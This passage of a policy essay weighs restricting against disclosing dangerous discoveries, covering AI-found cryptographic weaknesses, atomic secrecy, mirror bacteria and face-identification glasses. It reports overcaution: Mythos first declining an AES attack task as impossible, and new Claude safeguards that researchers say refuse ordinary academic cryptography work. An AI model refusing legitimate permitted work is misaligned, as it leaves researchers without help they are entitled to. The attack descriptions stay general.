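The essay calls for wider access to Mythos for researchers, including specialists in neglected kinds of software, but not necessarily for everyone. Anthropic had given the model to roughly 50 organisations, many of them makers of widely used software, and the essay accepts that letting them fix their products first was sensible. But those organisations lack the specialist knowledge to check every medical device, factory control system and regional bank. An attacker with that knowledge could use a similar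 model to find flaws they had missed.

It also recommends that Anthropic publish more about how well Mythos works. The company reported that outside contractors had agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but it did not report how often the model flagged flaws that did not exist. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos can attack software almost unaided or still needs experts to sort through its mistakes. Publishing it would help people judge Anthropic's decision to restrict the model and would help attackers very little. The security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models, so the restriction may have kept less from attackers than the announcement implied.

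### Resilience and the limits of restriction

Even a successful restriction covers only the technology that a developer controls. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want other defences in addition to training models to behave well and limiting who has them (non-proliferation, a term from nuclear policy). They favour many kinds of defence, but write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". Resilience here means the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand an attack and recover from it.

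The argument draws on a view that two of the three researchers set out in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They thought AI, like electricity and the internet, could transform society and still be a "normal" technology, one that people and organisations absorb and shape. On this view, the harm an AI model does depends partly on its abilities, but much also depends on the people and systems between the model and a victim.

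AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) gives examples of defences against the misuse of AI. Banks can block suspicious payments, social media companies can remove content, and security firms can fix security flaws in software. Fertiliser sellers and companies that make custom DNA can control the ingredients for dangerous weapons. These defences have a large advantage over restricting a model, because they still work if the attacker used a rival's model, stole one, or found the information in a library book.

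Hospitals can become stronger while developers keep dangerous models closed, so defenders of open weights need further arguments. The AI Frontiers essay warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies depend on a few companies for a technology they cannot inspect or change. Outsiders who have the weights can test a model for hidden faults, adapt it to their own work and keep their data away from its developer. By August 2025, developers had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

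The essay also disagrees with advocates of restriction about who should bear the burden of proof. The Centre for Future Generations asks developers to justify opening a model, whereas the essay argues that governments should permit open models unless there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. When there is little evidence, the Centre's rule favours restriction and the essay's favours open release. The essay acknowledges that open models are easier to misuse and harder to withdraw, and it would accept a requirement that outside experts test powerful models before release.

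Earlier defences of openness relied heavily on the lack of observed harm. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor reported very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed ones did. In one simulation, people with access to open models planned biological attacks no better than people who had only the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a clearer danger in open image generators, which people had widely used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Microsoft quickly fixed a closed model that people had used to make fake nude images of Taylor Swift, but nobody can force such a fix on downloaded copies of an open model.

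Those findings about language models provide little evidence about systems that can break into well-protected computers, as OpenAI says Astra can. The case for resilience now depends less on models being weak than on the expectation that strong ones will spread anyway.

Resilience is also slow to build. Kapoor and his colleagues think human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. But the same slowness holds back defenders, while a criminal gang can adopt a new tool without waiting for budget approval. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is already being adopted in American critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against its risks. The three advocates of resilience accept that institutions need serious reform, and that slowing change "can buy valuable time".

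The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, as Woollaston (2026) reported in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. Altman wants defences that would work against any new pathogen. With such defences, leaked instructions for making a virus would matter much less.

### The atomic scientists' campaign, 1945 to 1947

The classic attempt to make a technology safer by informing the public came from physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb. At first, wartime secrecy meant they could argue only inside the government. In June 1945, seven scientists led by James Franck at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory sent officials a report on the weapon's political consequences.

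Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years and that science could offer no effective defence against the bomb, so protection would have to come from international agreement. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan, because a surprise attack would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. They also doubted that Americans would approve of such an attack if they knew the bomb's effects. They closed with a plea for "effective international control of the means of nuclear warfare" (quoted in Vaynman, 2005). Days later a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The public first read the report in May 1946, after officials had removed or altered some of its sentences.

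By then the government had published its own account, a history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth, released on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Smyth Report explained the physics and described how the project made its bomb material, but left out the design of the bomb. Smyth wrote in the preface that responsibility for national policy rested on citizens, who could act wisely only if they were informed. He hoped that scientists and engineers would explain the subject to everyone else. The report also helped protect secrets, because it set the limit on what people who had worked on the project could discuss.

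Many of the scientists did as Smyth hoped. In November 1945 they founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, and early the next year it opened a headquarters in Washington to coordinate local groups at universities and laboratories. The federation says its founders believed they had a duty to educate the public about the dangers of the atomic age. In March 1946 it published *One World or None*, a cheap book of essays by Albert Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, which sold about 100,000 copies. In one essay the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to New York. The book argued that the bomb could not stay secret, that there was no defence against it, and that only international control could prevent a disaster.

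The campaign's clearest success was in Congress. In October 1945 President Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have created an atomic commission with sweeping powers and a large role for the armed forces. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, testified that such powers were necessary. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts the dispute that followed. Oppenheimer accepted the bill with some misgivings, but many scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, another project site, opposed it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that they feared military oversight would damage research. Truman withdrew his support by the end of November. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge, and Truman signed a version of it on 1 August 1946.

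The Federation of American Scientists says in *Our History* that it was "instrumental" in passing the law. An organisation's account of its own success deserves some suspicion, but the American Physical Society also credits the scientists' lobbying. The scientists won civilian control of atomic energy, but not the openness that many of them wanted. McMahon's original bill had included language in favour of sharing scientific information, but Congress tightened the secrecy provisions after news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946. The final law made most information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and allowed the death penalty for people who revealed it in order to harm the United States.

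Efforts to put atomic energy under international control failed. In June 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. The talks were deadlocked through 1947, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb.

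The two results probably differed largely because of who could act on the warning. Congress could establish civilian control by itself, and American voters could put pressure on its members. International control also needed the consent of the Soviet government, which American voters could not influence. The campaign may even have backfired. The historian Paul Boyer argued in 1985 that by frightening Americans, the scientists helped persuade them that they needed more bombs than their enemies. Still, a better campaign probably would not have produced an agreement, because Stalin had put a special committee in charge of building a Soviet bomb two weeks after Hiroshima, before the federation existed.

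## Warning of a danger while withholding the method

The Smyth Report, which left out the design of the atomic bomb, was an early compromise between restriction and disclosure. Developers of other technologies have since made similar compromises, announcing a danger so that people can prepare for it but withholding the method so that fewer people can use it.

The compromise works only if attackers can't reconstruct the method from the warning and defenders can protect themselves without knowing the method. A householder, for example, can replace a lock after hearing that burglars have learned to pick it. In December 2026 two AI companies tried this approach on a large scale, after their models had found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet. One of them, Anthropic, had found less serious weaknesses earlier in the year and published them in full.

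### HAWK and AES

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to chosen organisations, found both with little human help. Each discovery cost roughly $100,000 in computing, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

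One attack was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real website and not a copy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American cryptographic standards, was considering HAWK for future use, and the scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos found a flaw in about 60 hours, supervised by a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography.

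HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mythos found a previously unexploited symmetry in the grid that gives an attacker a shortcut to the secret key. For one small key size, the shortcut cut the expected work from about 2⁶⁴ steps to about 2³⁸, a factor of roughly 67 million. The larger keys remain impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as long to get the security they had expected, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

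The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for parties who share a secret key. The standard version that Mythos studied scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, mainly by removing the need to guess a value with 256 possibilities. The attack is still hopeless in practice, because the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, a number with 32 digits.

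Neither result affected any system in use, since nobody had deployed HAWK and the full AES cipher was unbroken. Anthropic therefore published almost everything, including technical papers, code that runs the HAWK attack, and the model's written reasoning as it found the main idea for the AES attack. It had told HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners. This is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which researchers first tell those who can fix a flaw, then tell the public after a deadline or a fix.

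Full publication let other people check the work. Anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is far too large to run, so people have to check the argument instead. Mythos took a week to find the attack, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The company ended its announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that attackers could use immediately. It thought universities, governments and industry should work out the answer together.

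### The weaknesses announced in December

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had been testing unreleased models "in recent months". The companies withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

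The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in the software. A bank can fix a programming mistake in its app by sending out an update, but every product that relies on weak mathematics has the same weakness, and the lasting remedy is usually to replace the algorithm.

Much of the internet's security relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key while others listen in. It uses calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers, which takes almost no time. Recovering the two numbers from the result could take longer than anyone can wait. Elliptic-curve cryptography starts from a point on a curve and repeats an operation a secret number of times. Anyone can see the first and last points, but working out the number of repetitions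 is hard.

A mathematical weakness is a shortcut for reversing such a calculation. A very good shortcut would let an attacker read private messages or forge the signature on a software update, while a modest one would only reduce the safety margin. The companies did not say how good their shortcuts were. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the leading laboratories had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

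Replacements for the vulnerable methods already existed because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers. A sufficiently large one, which nobody has yet built, could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so NIST had approved post-quantum standards that rely on different mathematical problems. Anthropic and OpenAI said the new weaknesses do not affect these standards. People could therefore protect themselves by switching to them without knowing what was wrong with the old methods.

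Switching is slow, however. An organisation has to find every place where it uses the old algorithms, including in products it bought. It then has to install software that supports the new ones and make sure its customers and suppliers can use them too. Some equipment cannot be updated and has to be replaced. According to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the real measure of readiness is agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another, rather than faith in any single algorithm.

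Before the December warnings, the US government expected the work to take years. An order President Trump signed in June set deadlines of 2030 for encryption keys and 2031 for digital signatures in the most important systems, and gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Even a fast switch can't protect encrypted information that spies have already copied and stored to decrypt later. This is a good reason to warn people before an attack becomes practical.

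### From private reports to public warnings

The public learned of the discoveries months after the government did. VandeHei reports that private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The administration then asked them to pause this work, fearing, among other things, that China would steal the results.

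The Financial Times reported on 4 December that the NSA also wanted any further work confined to small teams cooperating with the agency (timeline in Grubbs, *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, 2026). Reuters reported that all three companies had paused (cited in Constantin, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, 2026). The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was helping the companies defend against foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). But the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026), so it left the reports about cryptography largely unanswered.

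The first public warnings came on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. In one, the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use, and that these, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". In the other, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the national cyber director said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

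The two warnings are compatible. A military network may hold secrets that must be kept for decades, so its owners have reason to hurry even if nobody can break the encryption this year. But people who followed the news heard an urgent message and a reassuring one from the same agency on the same day.

Companies that run internet infrastructure mostly repeated the urgent message. Tsai (2026) collected many of the reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and four other firms issued a joint statement that night urging organisations to switch as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which helps run and protect many websites, said he had been briefed and wrote "Do not ignore this." He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery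 but saw "no immediate threat".

In Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

Some owners of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, seem to have moved their coins as a precaution. Within hours of the warning, four wallets untouched since the currency's first year each transferred 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure types of address.

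### Can anyone check the claim?

Outsiders could not examine the December discoveries as they had examined the HAWK attack. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people trust modern cryptography largely because of decades of open research, independent review and attempts to break it. A secret result has not had this scrutiny, at least in public. Goldwasser supports responsible disclosure of dangerous findings, including giving people time to prepare, and so accepts some secrecy. Goldwasser also has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

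The laboratories answer that the US government has seen the findings and worked with them on what to disclose and when. The British confirmation adds some support. But the public would have to trust intelligence agencies instead of independent cryptographers, and many cryptographers are reluctant to trust those agencies.

In principle, someone who can break a code can prove it without explaining how, for instance by recovering the secret key for a public test case. But this would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it is possible only if the attack is already practical. An attack that merely reduces the safety margin is harder to demonstrate. A hospital deciding whether to upgrade its encryption has little need for such proof, because the threat from quantum computers is reason enough to upgrade. Proof matters much more to anyone deciding whether to restrict research, since the case for restriction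 depends on how serious the weaknesses are.

### Did the warning confuse people?

A warning without details also leaves people guessing about what is wrong. In this case the timing added to the confusion. On 30 November, two days before the government's warnings, Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new standards. The research described a theoretical attack using quantum computers. Anthropic said it had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in some lattices. Goldwasser noted that the attack would need computing resources "of astronomical proportions".

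So within a week, the public heard that AI had raised doubts about lattices, that AI had found a problem with some other, unnamed cryptography, and that everyone should quickly switch to standards based largely on lattices. Matishak and Martin wrote on 2 December that it was unclear whether the government's warning referred to the lattice research. Anthropic and OpenAI said three days later that it did not. They could have prevented much of this confusion by saying so at the start, which would have revealed nothing about their methods.

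The companies can reply that their practical advice was clear throughout, because people did not need to know which algorithm was weak to know what to replace it with. They also gave the advice some credibility by making the switch themselves several years earlier than planned. Still, the advice was mainly for organisations with technical staff. An ordinary person who read that encryption was in danger could do little except install updates.

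### What rivals learned

Even a warning that withholds the method reveals to rivals that there is something to find. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, and advice to defenders can add to it. In its guidance on 2 December, the NSA told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, including some widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. It also suggested that 3,072-bit RSA might do as a stopgap.

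Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, made a specific guess within about a day. In a post that Tsai quotes, Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA and larger curves might be safe for now. Valsorda also reasoned that the attack must work on ordinary computers, because the discoveries came from AI companies and nobody had announced a breakthrough in quantum computing. On 7 December, the New York Times also named elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern, according to Grubbs.

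None of this is certain. The guidance did not say that anyone had weakened the methods on its list, and the NSA currently approves none of them for the government's most sensitive networks anyway. But if Valsorda is right, leaving out the algorithm's name achieved little, because it is hard to tell millions of defenders what to replace without also telling attackers which methods to examine.

Anthropic and OpenAI answer that "American labs are not the only research labs", so others are likely to make similar discoveries whether or not anyone warns the public. Rivals already had a reason to look, because the July results had shown that a model could find flaws experts had missed. The investor Nic Carter guessed that openly available Chinese models would reach the same discoveries in six to nine months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, thought 12 months more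 likely. If these guesses are roughly right, the warning gives defenders a useful head start, but one shorter than most organisations need to replace their encryption.

Knowing that a solution exists would probably shorten the search somewhat. Mythos at first declined to look for better attacks on AES because it considered the task impossible, and it made progress only after a researcher urged it to keep trying. This is one anecdote about one model, but it suggests that believing a problem is hopeless can be a barrier, which a public warning removes.

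### Limits on research

The strongest criticism has been about what happened alongside the warning. Goldwasser accepts being careful about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery down, because nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop looking, their adversaries can carry on.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument with approval in their 5 December statement. They said they test their models for this ability so that defenders have time to act, and that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Yet by then all three leading laboratories had reportedly paused such research. The two companies also promised in the statement to strengthen safeguards that stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

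Anthropic announced its new safeguards within days. Its usage policy now forbids customers from using Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems it relies on. The safeguards apply to everyone, including security professionals Anthropic has already vetted. This is stricter than the vetted-access schemes that advocates of restriction have proposed, which would exempt approved researchers.

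Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, considers the safety concerns legitimate but thinks broad limits on AI models would be a disaster. Engineers who want to replace a weak algorithm have to understand the attack on it, find the systems at risk, compare the alternatives and design something better. AI models could help with all of this, and Grubbs fears that the limits will take that help away when engineers need it most. Some of his colleagues say that models now refuse ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and independent researchers get none.

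Anthropic replies that the safeguards should affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models, and that it does not intend to stop people from adding encryption to an app or finding bugs in cryptographic code. It admits that the safeguards may block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and related mathematics such as number theory. The 0.006% figure is less reassuring than it looks because cryptographers make up a tiny share of Claude's users, so the safeguards could disrupt much of their research while affecting very few sessions overall. A better measure would be the share of cryptographers' legitimate requests that the safeguards refuse.

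The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case against further rules the NSA was reportedly considering. These would require security clearances for some research, limit what commercial users could do, and give the agency advance access to important findings. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, writes that the rules could be the most significant American controls on cryptographic research since the 1990s.

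Castro draws on two earlier episodes. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted communications while letting the government hold the keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually abandoned the plan. In 2013 leaked documents showed that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken cryptography, partly by influencing a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST later withdrew. The Clipper episode is good evidence that independent researchers catch mistakes that officials miss. The NSA episode shows why cryptographers distrust the agency when it asks for early access to their results. But neither involved a method that could have helped criminals break encryption worldwide, so they are weaker evidence on whether researchers should publish such a method.

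The laboratories have not fully answered, in public, the charge that a pause leaves defenders worse informed. Mowshowitz supports letting the government decide on the rules, but points out that if the leading laboratories stop looking for weaknesses, nobody on the defenders' side will know what is about to break. AI's general abilities would keep improving during the pause, so whoever resumed the work might quickly find many weaknesses. Mowshowitz would accept these drawbacks if the consequences of a break were bad enough. The critics and the companies agree more than their tone suggests. Goldwasser and Castro both support responsible disclosure, and mainly object to limits on looking for weaknesses.

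### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned the public about mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Their article in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024), called on researchers not to create the bacteria. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages to support the warning.

Many molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect such a bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. The scientists feared that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with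 little to stop it. They thought that making one was probably at least a decade away, and that nobody should try without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

This warning was easier to defend than the cryptographic one for two reasons. Nobody yet had a complete method to steal, so the scientists could publish their reasons for thinking mirror bacteria dangerous and let other biologists look for mistakes. Also, the people who most needed to hear the warning were the few researchers and funders able to advance work towards mirror bacteria, and they could act on it by stopping. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who co-wrote the article, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

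During 2025, scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Most of the disagreement was about earlier steps towards such organisms. Mirror-image molecules could be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and some chemists objected to limits on the tools for making them. One such tool is a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would build mirror proteins. It could help produce medicines, but it would be a large step towards a complete mirror cell.

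Critics often say the warning itself spread the idea. Few people outside the field had heard of mirror bacteria before December 2024, and newspapers around the world then explained why they might be unstoppable. Warnings about engineered viruses raise the same concern, known as an attention hazard. But the idea of mirror bacteria was already in the scientific literature, and the US National Science Foundation had funded early work towards mirror cells in 2019. If the scientists had kept quiet, their colleagues would probably have continued this work without knowing the risk. A terrorist who read the warning could not have built the organism with the technology of the time. That protection will weaken as the technology improves, so it may take decades to find out whether the warning did more good than harm.

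### The I-XRAY glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, published a warning about a much more immediate danger. They showed that someone wearing Meta's camera glasses could look at a stranger and learn the person's name, and often their address and phone number, in about a minute. Their system, I-XRAY, sent video from the glasses to a computer, which ran the faces through PimEyes, a face-search website. A language model then picked a likely name from the results, and the system looked up the person's details on websites that sell personal information.

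The students posted a video of themselves trying the system on strangers, but did not release the code. They also told people how to remove themselves from several of the databases it used. Their audience could therefore act immediately, unlike most readers of the cryptographic warnings, although each person had to opt out of each database separately. The students also named the commercial services they used and explained how they had connected them. A competent programmer could have rebuilt the system from that description, so withholding the code mainly stopped people who couldn't program.

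## How long a restriction lasts

A developer deciding whether to restrict a technology needs some idea of how long the restriction will hold. The restriction can end in four ways: other people make the same discovery, someone with access leaks the technology, someone steals it, or the developer releases it.

Groups working on the same problem often make the same discovery independently. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, separately found the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. Leaks can happen even faster; the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked after 12 days.

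In the best-known theft, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2026 of distilling Anthropic's models. Distilling, which is close to theft, means training a new model on an existing model's answers. If the accusation is true, a rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its files.

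Developers often end restrictions themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 after nine months. Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai, another Chinese company, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August while it finished safety work. That delay lasted less than three months, because by mid-October the research group Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking. Releases like these also weaken other companies' restrictions.

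### Fission research, 1939 to 1945

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began trying to keep nuclear research secret before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. From 1933 he looked for a chain reaction, in which particles released from one atom break up others. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with trusted colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and disliked the idea of secrecy. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), pieced together what happened next from private papers and interviews.

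In January 1939 Szilard learned in New York that uranium atoms could split, a process called fission. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons, the particles needed for a chain reaction.

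The Columbia physicists had found the same thing by then. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued with Fermi for hours. Fermi still thought secrecy was wrong, but he accepted the majority's wishes and asked the journal to hold the papers.

Szilard and his friends now tried to recruit everyone else. Under their plan, journals would record the date of each paper, so that nobody lost credit, but would not print it until it seemed safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts. A rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and the editor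 of the *Physical Review* helped. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, cabled the French.

Joliot refused. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributed this to a letter that had appeared in an American journal. Weart found several more reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much nearer than a bomb. They also expected private copies to reach Germany. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made their discovery, so the secret seemed to be out.

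The American physicists gave up their restriction after less than a month and published too. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Three German scientists wrote to their government about it, two of them to the War Office, and a British physicist warned his own. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in Germany and Britain, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

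Szilard had more success in 1940, after the war began. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. They found that graphite, a form of carbon, would work as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let the 1939 papers go ahead, changed his mind and asked Fermi to keep it secret.

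German physicists made their own measurement later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, thinks the mistake mattered less. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised in 1941 that impurities in the graphite could explain the result, but the army thought heavy water from occupied Norway would be cheaper than purer graphite. By early 1942 the army had also decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Keeping the figure secret probably slowed German work on a reactor, but whether it prevented a German bomb is much less clear. It also misled British researchers, who continued to regard carbon as an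 unlikely choice.

In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication, but in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process because they had not seen its connection with fission. Their mistake helped persuade others that informal requests were not enough. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, and within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed on the subject, without any government involvement.

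The absence of papers on fission was itself a clue to secret work. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had helped make. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flyorov concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one. His letter was not Moscow's only warning, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941.

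After the war, many of the project's scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts. In late 1945 nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, led by William Stephens, set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details, which displeased the War Department. The scientists were right that others could work out the physics. But the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, even though it had capable physicists and a stolen design. It spent much of that time finding uranium and building the plants to turn it into plutonium.

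### The double discovery of public-key cryptography

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, although anyone could read about the idea in an academic journal for the last 21 of them.

According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the inventor, James Ellis, was intrigued by an idea that the US government had classified. The receiver of a message adds noise to the line and later subtracts it, so the sender needs no key. In January 1970 Ellis showed that written messages could in principle work in a similar way, but his scheme was far from practical. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, essentially the one now called RSA, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

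Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of GCHQ's work, published the basic idea in 1976, with a method much like Williamson's. Three researchers at MIT announced RSA the next year. Secrecy therefore kept the basic idea from the public for almost seven years, RSA for about four, and Williamson's method for about two. GCHQ published its own account in December 1997.

Britain seems to have gained little from the secrecy. It may have stopped foreign governments from using the technique to protect their own messages for a few years, though they would have needed suitable computers. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that GCHQ was reluctant to use the invention because it was unsure that the method was foolproof. In December 1977, more than a year after Diffie and Hellman's paper, Ellis wrote that the agency was only considering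 possible applications, and that many people there worried about impostors. Diffie and Hellman had already published the idea of digital signatures, which addressed that problem.

Secrecy also made the method harder to trust. Williamson noted in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* that his system was secure only if nobody found a good way to solve a certain mathematical problem. Outside mathematicians could not test this because they had never heard of the system. American researchers got the patents and, until 1997, all the credit. The public lost less than it might seem, because few people had a computer in the early 1970s.

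### The LLaMA leak

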